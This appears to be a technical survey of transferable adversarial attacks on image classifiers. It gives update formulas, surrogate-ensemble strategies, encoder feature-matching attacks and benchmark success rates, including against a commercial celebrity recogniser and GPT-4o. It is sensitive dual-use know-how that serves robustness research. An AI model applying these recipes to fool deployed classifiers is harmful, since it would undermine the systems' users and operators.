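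The game has an exact solution for logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum w·x and turns it into a probability. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. As with any linear classifier, the attacker can move the sum by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the total of the absolute weights. So the best classifier for the builder is the w* that minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

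If none of the weights in w* is zero, the best generator for the attacker is

g*(x, y) = x − y ε sign(w*)

Every input in a class moves by the same amount towards the other class, and the generator needs no randomness. Neither side can then improve its result by changing only its own choice, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The condition about zero weights covers features that the attacker can erase completely, like the one in the cat and dog example. The best classifier therefore gives such a feature no weight, and the formula does not determine how far to move it.

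### How far the guarantee goes

*Adversarial Example Games* proves that "max" and "min" can change places, and hence that an equilibrium exists, provided that the loss and the distance measure are convex, that the generator can produce any change within the budget, and that the hypothesis class is convex. A class is convex if averaging the outputs of any two of its classifiers gives another classifier in the class. Linear classifiers on fixed features form a convex class, as do all possible functions. Neural networks of a fixed architecture do not, because averaging two of them generally requires a larger network. The paper states that its proof does not cover neural networks, but argues that they are close enough to convex to approximate the equilibrium.

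The set containing only A and C is not convex either. At ε = 0.15, an attacker who goes first can guarantee a 50% success rate, while one who waits for the builder's choice succeeds every time. The order of play therefore matters unless the builder can also choose at random. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) that their version of the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) studies the case where both do.

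An attacker who goes first does not need an equilibrium. Once the generator is fixed, the attacker is guaranteed at least the lowest loss that any classifier in the class can reach, whether or not the class is convex. That lowest loss is hard to find because training a neural network does not necessarily produce the best classifier in the class. The target may therefore have a lower loss on the altered inputs than the representative classifier did, so the loss that the attacker measures may overstate the guarantee.

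A more serious problem is that the game guarantees a level of loss, while the attacker wants errors. Suppose that the builder can also use the average of A and C, which is the classifier 2x2. It gives the input (0.1, 0.2) the same score of 0.4. At ε = 0.15, the attacker can lower x2 only to 0.05, which leaves a score of 0.1. Under the loss used in logistic regression, the attack raises this classifier's loss from 0.513 to 0.644. The label stays correct whatever the attacker does, so the guaranteed success rate is zero even though the guarantee on the loss holds.

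Maximising loss can be a poor strategy even when A and C are the only candidates. The mixture that maximises the guaranteed loss uses the attack on A about 75% of the time and the attack on C about 25%. The attack on C pushes the score much further below zero, so it produces the same average loss with fewer uses. But this mixture guarantees a success rate of only 25%, half of what the coin toss guarantees.

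And none of these guarantees applies unless the class contains the target.

### The results of 2020

The experiments in *Adversarial Example Games* used small images and the networks of the time. In one test, the attacker knew that the target was a ResNet-18 (a common image classifier) but had a different set of 10,000 training images from the same source. With a budget of 0.03125, or about 8/255, the generator's attacks succeeded on 87.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 84.0% for the best of four earlier methods. On handwritten digits, the new method and the best earlier one tied at 89.5%.

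The generator's advantage was much larger when the target had a different architecture, although the attacker knew the training data in those tests. With the older VGG-16 as the source network, the generator caused error rates of 85.2% to 97.5% across five kinds of target, compared with 58.8% to 65.1% for the best earlier method.

The paper also reports tests on three hardened CIFAR-10 targets. The attacker again knew each target's architecture but used only unhardened networks of their own. Two of the targets had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made on other models. The third was a public model hardened by ordinary adversarial training.

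| Target | Error on unaltered images | Best earlier attack | *Adversarial Example Games* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ensemble adversarial training | 16.8% | 33.1% | 52.2% |
| Wide ResNet, ensemble adversarial training | 12.8% | 28.8% | 49.9% |
| Public model, adversarial training | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.6% |

The last row is consistent with the concern about loss and errors. The attack beat every earlier method on the adversarially trained model but raised its error by only 8.7 percentage points. The model still correctly labelled about nine in ten of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack. If a class contains a model like this, no attack of comparable strength can be guaranteed to cause many more errors in every model in the class.

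The paper left larger images as an open problem, because training two networks against each other is difficult and becomes harder with scale.

### Successors in 2026

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) apply a similar game to ordinary photographs in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*. They start with one public network, a ResNet-50. Their algorithm searches for a damaging change to a photo while adjusting the network's parameters to resist that change. A further term favours parameters that label the unaltered photo correctly, much like the λ term in the 2020 game. An outer loop learns a good starting point for the search. They tested the method on ten other networks, including three hardened ones and three transformers (a newer type of design), and report an average gain of 26.2% in attack success when they added it to 16 existing attacks.

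This partly solves the problem of scale, but it gives up the hypothesis class. The algorithm takes a few steps and then restores the original parameters for the next batch of photos, so the opponent always stays close to one existing network. The theoretical analysis concerns whether the optimisation converges and does not guarantee success against models that the attacker has not seen.

In another paper, *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, the same three researchers (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) chose the average instead, maximising the expected loss over random variations of a single surrogate's parameters. They report better transfer to 12 other models, and acknowledge that the variations are a local approximation around the surrogate, not a distribution over unknown targets. This distinction is important for an upcoming model because a network with slightly different parameters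 is a plausible guess at what a builder would get by training the same design again, but a poor guess at a new design.

### Bounds for unseen models

In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study how well an attack on a set of surrogates works against a model outside the set. They treat the surrogates and the target as draws from a distribution of possible models. They define an altered input's transferability error as how far its expected loss falls below the highest that any change within the budget could achieve, and prove an upper limit on this error. Other things being equal, the limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of surrogates, so halving it takes four times as many surrogates. The limit is also lower if the surrogates depend less on one another. In their experiments, attacks on a separately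 trained ResNet-18 did better as the number of surrogates grew to 18.

An attack with a small transferability error can still fail often. If A and C are equally likely and ε is 0.15, always attacking A is as good as any other choice, so it has no transferability error when counted in successes, but it fails half the time. The main version of the proof assumes that the surrogates and the target come from the same distribution. Yao and colleagues discuss an extension to different distributions, but an attacker preparing for next year's models does not know how different they will be.

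Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, include that difference in the bound. Roughly, the expected failure on future targets is at most the sum of:

- the failure on the surrogates
- the sharpness, which is how much that failure can rise if the altered input moves slightly
- the discrepancy between the surrogates and the targets
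- a sampling term that falls as the number of surrogates grows, plus a constant

The attacker can measure the first two terms on their own machine. In its simplest version, the discrepancy is the largest difference between average failure on the targets and average failure on the surrogates, among altered inputs that do well on the surrogates. Nobody can calculate it without the targets. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and use the term only as a reason to choose surrogates with varied weaknesses.

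The sampling term is also large in practice. For images with 3,072 input values, it is still slightly above 1 with 500 surrogates if the neighbourhood used to measure sharpness has the same radius as the budget. Because 1 already means certain failure, attackers cannot use such a bound to estimate how likely they are to succeed, though it may still give them useful guidance.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) ask a more basic question: if every model in a class has some weakness, is there one attack that works on all of them? Their attacker sends a batch of inputs without seeing any model, and the defender can do all of its computation, including training, after receiving the batch. Of the settings studied in theory, this is about as close as any to attacking an upcoming model. The attacker is not limited to small changes,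 but the defender must be unable to tell the batch from natural inputs.

For classification, their answer is yes, if the attacker has enough computing power. They prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that works on all sufficiently small defenders or a defence that holds against all sufficiently small attackers. "Sufficiently small" means using less than about the square root of the other side's computation. Ignoring constants, an attacker with 10^24 operations could be sure of such an attack only against defenders with fewer than 10^12, and only for tasks that have no good defence. Even then, at one setting of the proof's parameters, the attack is guaranteed to cause errors on only 21% of the batch. The theorem does not identify which tasks have such an attack and which have a defence. A company training a large image classifier will also usually have more computing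 power than the people trying to fool it.

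## Using surrogate models in place of the future one

Even without a useful guarantee from theory, an attacker can prepare adversarial examples on existing classifiers and count on them to transfer to the future one. The attacker chooses one or more of these surrogates, searches for the change within the budget that raises their combined loss the most, and tries to stop before the change works only on them. Fooling a surrogate almost every time is easy. Most of the research is about the harder problem of getting the same altered input to fool other classifiers.

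### The basic attack

The usual search repeats the gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues many times, each time moving every input value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss:

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(x_t), y)) )

Here x_t is the altered input after t steps, and "clip" keeps each value within ε of the original. If ε is 16/255 and α is 1.6/255, a value can reach this limit in ten steps. In a targeted attack, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and each step lowers the loss instead of raising it.

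With N surrogates, the attacker maximises their average loss:

maximise over δ: (1/N) × [ℓ(f₁(x + δ), y) + … + ℓ(f_N(x + δ), y)], with no value in δ larger than ε

The update stays the same, except that it uses the gradient of this average.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 such attacks and tested them under the same conditions, on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255. An attack that took a single large step on a ResNet-50 fooled that network on 49.2% of the photos and four transformers on an average of 16.0%. Ten plain steps fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but the transformers on only 12.3%. The extra steps doubled the attack's success on the surrogate but lowered it on every other model tested, including VGG-16, another convolutional network, where it fell from 54.6% to 36.5%.

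The attack overfits to the surrogate, much as a classifier overfits when it memorises its training examples. The later steps follow details of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share. One simple precaution is to hold out an existing classifier, test the adversarial examples on it during the attack, and stop when their success rate no longer improves, though this only shows how well the attack works on today's models.

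### Ways to avoid overfitting

Most improvements to the basic attack reduce overfitting. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues' benchmark for one or two attacks of each kind. The last column averages their figures for the four transformers, none of which served as a surrogate.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten plain steps | 99.6% | 12.3% |
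| One large step | 49.2% | 16.0% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 22.8% |
| Momentum with random resizing (DIM) | 98.7% | 40.5% |
| Momentum with gradients from nearby inputs (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6% | 46.7% |
| Momentum on four surrogates | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Loss on intermediate features (BFA) | 98.4% | 73.5% |
| Trained generator (LTP) | 99.6% | 78.9% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| Random transformations and nearby inputs (OPS) | 99.8% | 94.8% |

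The figures count every wrong label, including any the transformers would have given the unaltered photo, and the perturbation budget is twice the common 8/255, so the figures are more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting how often an attack would succeed against a future model.

**Steadier gradients.** Momentum replaces the current gradient in the update with a running total:

g_{t+1} = μ g_t + ∇ℓ / ‖∇ℓ‖₁

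The attacker then moves each value by α in the direction given by the sign of g_{t+1}. The number μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign between steps, the contributions largely cancel, whereas a consistent gradient builds up. The inconsistent part is more likely to reflect quirks of the surrogate.

Other attacks in this group also take gradients at several points near the current input. Some search for a flat region, where the loss stays high if the input moves slightly. Suppose one change gives a loss of 5 on the surrogate but only 0.5 if a few pixels shift a little, while another gives a loss of 4 that never falls below 3.5 nearby. The first works better against the surrogate, but the second is more likely to fool an unseen network, because that network responds to the same image slightly differently, much as if the image had shifted.

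**Random input changes.** An attacker can also resize, shift or rotate the image at random before each gradient calculation, and look for a change that survives:

maximise over δ: the average of ℓ(f(T(x + δ)), y) over random transformations T

A network given a resized image behaves like a slightly different network given the original, so resizing lets the attacker imitate many surrogates with one. Gu and colleagues report that transfer improved considerably when images were resized more often, while success on the surrogate fell much less.

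These transformations may also help because networks can give a picture the same label while relying on different parts of it. In an example from *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), a ResNet-18 and a transformer both recognise a snake, but the ResNet-18 focuses on its belly and the transformer on its head and tail. An attack that disguises only the belly would probably not fool the transformer. Cutting the picture into pieces and moving or rotating them makes the surrogate use other parts of the snake, so the attack has to disguise those too.

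**Losses on intermediate features.** Networks differ in how their final layers turn features into a label, so some attacks try to disrupt the features in a middle layer. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) concludes from earlier work that attacks on basic visual features, such as edges and textures, generalise better than attacks on one model's boundary between classes.

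The choice of features matters a lot, though. BFA, which tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other models probably share, reached 73.5% on the transformers. FIA, an influential earlier method of the same kind, reached only 24.7%, barely more than momentum alone.

A trained generator, like the one in *Adversarial Example Games*, uses the same parameters for thousands of photos, so it is less able to exploit the surrogate's reaction to any one photo. Most of the generators in the benchmark are trained against fixed networks instead of an opponent that adapts, and their results are uneven. LTP, for example, fooled one transformer on 98.4% of the photos and another on 53.5%.

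The best result in the table comes from OPS, which combines these methods by applying random transformations to the image and sampling random changes around it. This takes many more gradient calculations, but someone preparing for a model that comes out next year probably has time to run them. Wang and colleagues complain that papers seldom report the extra computation.

Targeted attacks overfit to the surrogate models even more. An attack that simply averaged over four convolutional networks made ResNet-50 give the chosen wrong label on 99.7% of the photos, but succeeded on at most 0.9% against any of the transformers. The best untargeted attack prepared on a single ResNet-50, which learns a combination of image transformations during the attack, averaged 73.7% on the transformers. An attacker who will accept any wrong label therefore has a much better chance against an unknown model.

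### How many surrogates to use

In the benchmark, going from one surrogate to four raised the momentum attack's average success on the transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went much further. They made targeted attacks on up to 64 public image classifiers at once, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on seven others with different designs. The success rate followed a simple formula:

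attack success rate = α log N + C

In this formula, α depends on the target's design, and C depends on the attack's settings and the label the attacker wants. Each doubling of the surrogates adds the same number of percentage points. If one surrogate gives 20% and two give 30%, four should give 40% and 64 should give 80%. The formula would reach 100% at 256 surrogates, so it must eventually stop holding. Each doubling also costs twice as much as the last, and the attacker may run out of good public models before running out of money.

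When Liu and colleagues used only a few surrogates, their results varied widely depending on which ones they picked. This is a problem for a no-query attacker, who cannot check whether they picked well. A larger set reduces the role of luck, even if its average success is only a little higher.

Liu and colleagues also argue theoretically that the gap between the attack's expected loss and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Like the bound of Yao and colleagues, this argument assumes that the surrogates come from the same distribution as the targets, but it also assumes that they are drawn independently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their public models, all trained on the ImageNet photo collection, do not strictly meet these conditions.

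The attack's success also depends on the target label. In another test, with 12 public CLIP models as surrogates and a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned a cat in its descriptions of 99% of the pictures altered to suggest one. For cars, the figure was 52%.

Adding surrogates does not always help. When Liu and colleagues simply averaged the gradients of many ordinary networks, the gradients increasingly cancelled out and the attack stalled. In the earlier example, the attack on classifier A lowers x1 and the attack on classifier C raises it, so averaging the two removes most of the information about x1. The logarithmic formula held only for algorithms that reduce this conflict, for example by favouring changes on which the networks' gradients agree.

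The benchmark results suggest the opposite, at least for small sets of surrogates. With four surrogates, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues built on (CWA) averaged 39.7% on the transformers, compared with 54.4% for the plain average. Three other methods of adjusting the average made almost no difference. Gradient conflict may become serious only with many more surrogates. The benchmark also used fewer steps and counted any wrong label as a success, so the two results are not directly comparable.

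The variety of surrogates seems to matter more than how many are used at once. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) compared a fixed set of three surrogates with an attack that selects three from a pool of four. The average success rate was 40.6% with the fixed set and 45.2% with selection from the pool. Using all four throughout also gave 45.2%, but selection used about 28% less memory.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, found that transfer did not depend on whether the attack used one, three, five or seven surrogates. But all their networks, including the targets, were ResNet-18s trained on the same photos with different random seeds, so extra surrogates added little new information. If an attacker expects the builder to retrain a known design, one or two networks of that design may be enough. An attacker who doesn't know the design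 needs surrogates that differ from one another.

Fine-tuning one network and sampling many versions of it is another way to get variety, and it takes less compute. This method (MBA) had an average success rate of 71.0% against the transformers, the highest of the benchmark's untargeted ensemble attacks.

### Why attacks transfer at all

*RobustBlack* (2024) lists several published explanations of why different networks share weaknesses. One is that the gradients of two models often point in similar directions, so a step that increases one model's loss is likely to increase the other's, especially if the loss is smooth. Another is that the inputs that fool a model fill large connected regions, so the regions for two models are likely to overlap. Both explanations describe what the models have in common more than they explain why they have it in common.

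A third explanation is that photographs contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that people do not notice. If pictures of cats in a large collection tend to have a certain faint texture, any network trained on the collection will do better by using that texture, whatever its architecture. An attacker who adds or removes the texture will then fool most of these networks.

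Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose a mechanism inside the network. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions. A ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes the 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers. The features' directions therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another, so evidence for one feature affects how strongly the network registers others.

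In a toy network with three features and two dimensions, "cat" points along (1, 0), "dog" points along (0, 1), and "car" has to share those two dimensions, pointing along (−0.71, 0.71). The network measures each feature by how far its internal state extends in that feature's direction. A picture with cat evidence of 1 produces the state (1, 0). If the attacker adds car evidence of 0.8, the state becomes (0.43, 0.57), and the network reads 0.43 for cat, 0.57 for dog and 0.09 for car. It therefore labels the picture "dog", although the picture contains no evidence of a dog.

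Now suppose another network represents car along (−0.71, −0.71) instead. The same altered picture produces the state (0.43, −0.57), which gives 0.43 for cat and −0.57 for dog, so the label stays "cat". The attack transfers only if the second network arranges its features similarly.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks whose packing they could control. The changes found by a standard attack closely matched those their theory predicted, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. As the arrangements of two networks became more alike, transfer rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on image transformers, most of which they had given an artificially narrow layer. They describe the packing as sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, so it may be only part of the explanation in ordinary classifiers.

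The arrangement of the features depends on which of them tend to occur together in the training data. If that is the main reason adversarial examples transfer, an attacker has some reason to expect examples prepared on current models to work on an upcoming one. Objects that often appear together in photos now, such as cats and sofas, will probably still appear together in the new model's training data.

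But architecture also matters. Awad and colleagues found strong transfer between ordinary models of the same family, such as a small and a larger version of one transformer. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), the success of one attack was more closely tied to whether the two detectors shared a backbone (the main network that extracts features), while the success of another was more closely tied to whether they shared pre-training and training data. Because two models can be similar enough for one attack but not another, an attacker who is unsure what the future model will share with today's might do better to combine several methods than to pick the one with the highest benchmark score.

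Defences can also make a surrogate unlike the future model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that simple attacks transferred well between hardened classifiers of different architectures but weakly in other pairings.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta and colleagues argue that transfer depends on what the attacker alters. The attacker can alter the input, such as the pixels of a photo, or a representation, which is the list of numbers that a network computes partway through. They say that attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on a representation transfer only if the two networks' representations are aligned.

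Their theory starts from a network that computes a representation φ(x) and then a weighted sum of it:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network computes the same function as the first, but its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. Q cancels in the output, so when the attacker changes the input by δ, both networks still give identical outputs and the attack transfers perfectly.

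If the attacker instead adds d directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · d and the second's by w · (Qd), which are usually different. For example, in two dimensions, let w be (1, 0), d be (0.5, 0), and Q be a quarter turn. Then Qd is (0, 0.5), so the first network's output rises by 0.5 while the second's doesn't change.

For a random rotation in H dimensions, Gupta and colleagues show that the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of the effect is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first network. With 512 dimensions that is 3.5%, and the chance of keeping at least a fifth of the effect is below 1 in 10,000.

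They then tested the idea on ten ResNet-18s that classified CIFAR-10 images with about 95% accuracy. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single change that would give all of them a particular wrong label. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. Changes to a representation worked on the attacked networks but hardly ever on the others. The occasional exceptions came from the first layer, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. They also report the same pattern in language models, where attacks on representations transferred between fine-tuned versions of one model but not between independently developed models.

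The theory is more convincing about representations than about inputs. It assumes that the two networks give the same output for every possible input, including altered ones, which guarantees that an attack on the input transfers. Real classifiers agree on most natural photos but may disagree on altered ones. A and C both label the input (0.1, 0.2) correctly, but no single change within a budget of 0.15 fools both. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

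This argument is compatible with that of Stevinson and colleagues, who trace transfer to similar representations. An attack on the input depends on the angles between features, and a rotation leaves those angles unchanged. Two networks can therefore have completely different numbers in their representations and still have the same interference between cat, dog and car.

Some attacks use a loss on intermediate features. The attacker uses the surrogate's representation to decide how to alter a photo but changes only the pixels, because an attacker without access to the target can change nothing else. The altered photo works on a future model to the extent that the same pixels also disturb that model's features, even if it represents the photo differently.

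### An attacker with almost no data

All these attacks need at least one good surrogate. In the no-box setting that Li and colleagues studied in 2020, the attacker can't download a surrogate and has at most 20 images to train one.

Li and colleagues used auto-encoders because an ordinary classifier would just memorise the images. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then produces an image from the code. A standard one learns to reproduce its input, which it can do without learning to tell a cat from a dog, so they gave the network harder tasks. In one version it had to restore rotated images, and in another it had to restore images cut into four tiles and shuffled.

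The best version used the labels. Suppose the attacker has ten pictures of cats and ten of dogs. They pick one cat picture and one dog picture as prototypes, and train the network to produce the cat prototype from any picture of a cat and the dog prototype from any picture of a dog. For an image x with prototype p, the training loss is the squared distance between the two pictures:

‖Dec(Enc(x)) − p‖²

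Here Enc compresses the image and Dec produces the new one. The network can only do this well if it tells the classes apart. To use it as a classifier, we check which prototype its output is closer to. It labelled 73.12% of unseen images correctly this way, compared with 68.49% and 63.65% for two ordinary designs trained on the same few images. Guessing would give 50%.

To attack a picture of a cat, the attacker changes it so that the network's output moves away from the cat prototype and towards a dog prototype. They then push the network's intermediate features further in the same direction, which makes the change transfer better. They have to train a new network for each picture they alter.

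Li and colleagues tested the attack on eight ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the common 8/255. Lower accuracy in the table means a better attack.

| Surrogate | Training images | Average accuracy of the eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% |
| Standard auto-encoder | 20 | 57.78% |
| Restoring shuffled tiles | 20 | 46.04% |
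| Restoring rotated images | 20 | 45.35% |
| Prototypes, one decoder | 20 | 33.94% |
| Prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.26% |
| Public ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

The comparison in which 20 images surprisingly did better than 1.2 million is not quite fair to the larger surrogate. Li and colleagues attacked the ResNet-50 with 300 plain steps, the method that overfits most in the 2026 benchmark, whereas their own attack included the extra stage on intermediate features. An attacker who can download a ResNet-50 today would almost certainly do better by using it with a modern method.

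They also attacked a commercial system for recognising celebrities, hosted by Clarifai. Surrogates trained on ten photos of faces each reduced its accuracy from 100% to 15.40%. A public face recogniser trained on millions of images did only slightly better as a surrogate, reducing accuracy to 14.29%. The large dataset mattered more when the attacker had less room to change the image. With a smaller budget of 0.08, accuracy fell to 33.67% using the ten-photo surrogates and 21.85% using the public recogniser.

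*No Query, No Access* (2025) addresses a similar problem for text. Its attacker has only the texts they want a classifier to get wrong, has no access to the classifier or its training data, and sends no queries. Extra distortion helps attacks on images transfer, but text leaves less room for it because readers can see each altered word, whereas an attacker can spread a change to an image thinly over thousands of pixels.

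## Attacks on a public model from which the future classifier is built

If the builder starts from a public encoder, the attacker can download part of the future classifier before the builder begins work, instead of relying on a surrogate that only resembles it.

Typically, the builder takes an encoder E and trains a small classifier F, called the head, to turn the encoder's features into labels. The finished model gives a picture x the label F(E(x)). This saves the builder a lot of data and computation because the encoder has already learned useful features from a large collection of pictures. When the attacker starts work, F does not exist, and the attacker may not know which classes it will distinguish. But E is finished and public, and it usually contains most of the future model's parameters.

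### Matching the features of a chosen picture

The head receives only the features, so if two pictures have identical features, every possible head gives them the same label. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* uses this fact. The attacker chooses a picture x_t, which the paper calls the "threat image", and looks for a change δ that gives the picture x almost the same features:

‖E(x + δ) − E(x_t)‖₂ ≤ η, with δ within the budget ε

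If η is zero, F(E(x + δ)) equals F(E(x_t)) whatever F is. An attack on a surrogate has no comparable guarantee.

In practice the features match only approximately, so the head matters. Suppose F chooses between two labels using the sign of a weighted sum of the features, with weights w. An error of η in the features can change this sum by at most η‖w‖₂, so the altered picture gets the same label as x_t if the sum for x_t is more than η‖w‖₂ from zero.

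For example, suppose that the encoder produces two features, that the chosen picture has the features (3, 1), and that the attacker gets the altered picture to (2.8, 1.1), a distance of about 0.22. One builder trains a head that labels a picture "dog" if the first feature exceeds the second. The difference is 2 for the chosen picture and 1.7 for the altered one, so the head labels both "dog". Another builder uses the same encoder to sort photos by scene, with a head that labels a picture "indoors" if the two features add up to more than 3.95. The sum is 4.0 for the chosen picture and 3.9 for the altered one, so the head labels only the chosen picture "indoors". The attack works on the first classifier and fails on the second, and the attacker could not have known either decision boundary in advance.

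The attacker also chooses a picture rather than a label. One head might label a photo of a dog on a sofa "dog", while another might label it "indoors". If the head mislabels the chosen picture, an altered picture that matches it well will get the same wrong label.

The mismatch between representations that Gupta and colleagues described is not a problem here, because the attacker and the builder have the same encoder.

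### What fine-tuning does to the match

The builder may also fine-tune the encoder, which means continuing to train its parameters along with the head. This turns E into a slightly different encoder, E′. Let Δ(x) = E′(x) − E(x) be the distance and direction in which fine-tuning moves the features of x. The new gap between the altered picture and the chosen one is then at most

η + ‖Δ(x + δ) − Δ(x_t)‖₂

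So fine-tuning can move the features any distance without mattering, as long as it moves both pictures' features in the same way. If it adds (0.5, −0.2) to both, the gap is still 0.22. But if the chosen picture stays at (3, 1) and the altered one moves to (1.9, 2.0), the first head no longer classifies the altered picture as "dog". This could well happen, because the altered picture still looks like, say, a cat, and the builder may be training the encoder to recognise cats.

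How often an attack on the public encoder also works on the classifier depends on how much the builder changes the encoder. Builders usually change it little because they want to keep what it has already learned. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, say that the attacks depend on this stability, which gives the attacker something close to full access. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) had similarly suggested that each output of a fine-tuned model may be roughly a weighted sum of the original model's outputs, so a change that disrupts the original will probably disrupt the fine-tuned model too. This is a hypothesis about typical models, and heavy fine-tuning may break the connection.

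### From any wrong label to a chosen one

The first attacks on public encoders were untargeted. Ban and Dong's 2022 attack strengthens the responses of the encoder's early layers, which fine-tuning tends to change little. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which computes a single change that the attacker can add to any picture. The change pushes each picture's features as far as possible from their original position and alters fine textures, on which image networks rely heavily.

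Pushing features away lacks the guarantee that matching them provides. If a head uses only the first feature, changing the second by any amount won't affect the label. Fine-tuning can also undo a small push. Zhou and colleagues observed that some pictures that had only just left their class in the original encoder got the correct label again after fine-tuning moved the borders between classes. AdvEncoder therefore tries to move a picture's features a long way.

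The tests of AdvEncoder covered encoders from 14 self-supervised training methods, which learn from pictures without labels. The budget was 10/255, slightly more than the common 8/255. Success ranged from 30.11% to 97.42%, depending on the encoder, the pictures the attacker had and the builder's task. In one comparison on six encoders, AdvEncoder averaged about 56%, and the best of three versions of Ban and Dong's attack averaged about 42%. AdvEncoder still worked well after full fine-tuning, although that test covered only one of the training methods. A patch covering 3% of the picture did better than the faint change, averaging over 90% success, but people can see it.

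*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) considers an attacker who has the public encoder, a vision transformer, and the specific pictures they want to alter. The builder then fine-tunes all or a small part of the parameters, and the attacker does not know the finished model's parameters or architecture. This setting fits someone who wants to protect their own photos.

In May 2026, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* went from any wrong label to a chosen one by matching features. The attacker trains a generator, which produces a separate change for each picture, to minimise

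2 × ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_t)‖₂ + ‖δ‖₂

The first term brings the features together and the second keeps the change small. Raising the weight of the first term from 2 to 5 increased the success rate to 100% on all three datasets in that test, but made the changes noticeable.

Making a separate change for each picture matters much more here than in an untargeted attack. A single change can push pictures of cats, ships and lorries away from their usual features, since any direction will do, but it can hardly bring them all to the same point. The average success rate on the three datasets was 34.94%, 76.08% and 9.13% with a single shared change, and above 99.9% on each with the generator.

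### Success by dataset and encoder

The main experiment used ten ResNet-18 encoders, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different method. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained heads for three tasks: CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of everyday objects and animals) and Animals-10 (photos of ten kinds of animal). They also varied which pictures the attacker had for training the generator.

The table shows how often the altered pictures got the same label as the chosen picture, averaged over the ten encoders. Each task has ten classes, so about 10% of the pictures would typically have that label without any attack.

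| Attacker's pictures | Builder's task: CIFAR-10 | Builder's task: STL-10 | Builder's task: Animals-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
| STL-10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
| Animals-10 | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

Success rates varied widely around the 60.83% average. With CIFAR-10 as the attacker's data, success on Animals-10 was 98.25% for an encoder trained with the SupCon method but 21.20% for one trained with MoCo v3. Success was below 40% for four of the ten encoders and above 95% for three, even though all ten had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs.

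An attacker with a public encoder can test altered pictures in advance by training their own classification heads on the encoder. The results can be badly misleading if the test uses a different task from the future classifier's. The attack on the MoCo v3 encoder succeeded 99.98% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 21.20% of the time on Animals-10.

Much of the problem seems to have come from the attacker's pictures rather than from special resistance in the encoder. Training the generator on STL-10 instead raised the success rate against MoCo v3 on Animals-10 to 65.63%, and training it on Animals-10 raised the rate to 91.19%. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, while Animals-10 shares only cats, dogs and horses. An attacker who does not know the builder's task would therefore do better to collect a wide range of pictures.

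Success also depends on which picture the attacker matches. In a test on the SupCon encoder, the average success rate was 100% for a picture of a sheep and 83.69% for one of a butterfly.

The attacker may also guess the wrong encoder. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by altering pictures using one encoder and trying them on the others. When the two encoders differed, the average success rate was between about 56% and 81%, depending on which encoder the attacker used. Individual results ranged from 3.61% to 99.87%. The encoders were still similar, because they shared an architecture and training pictures.

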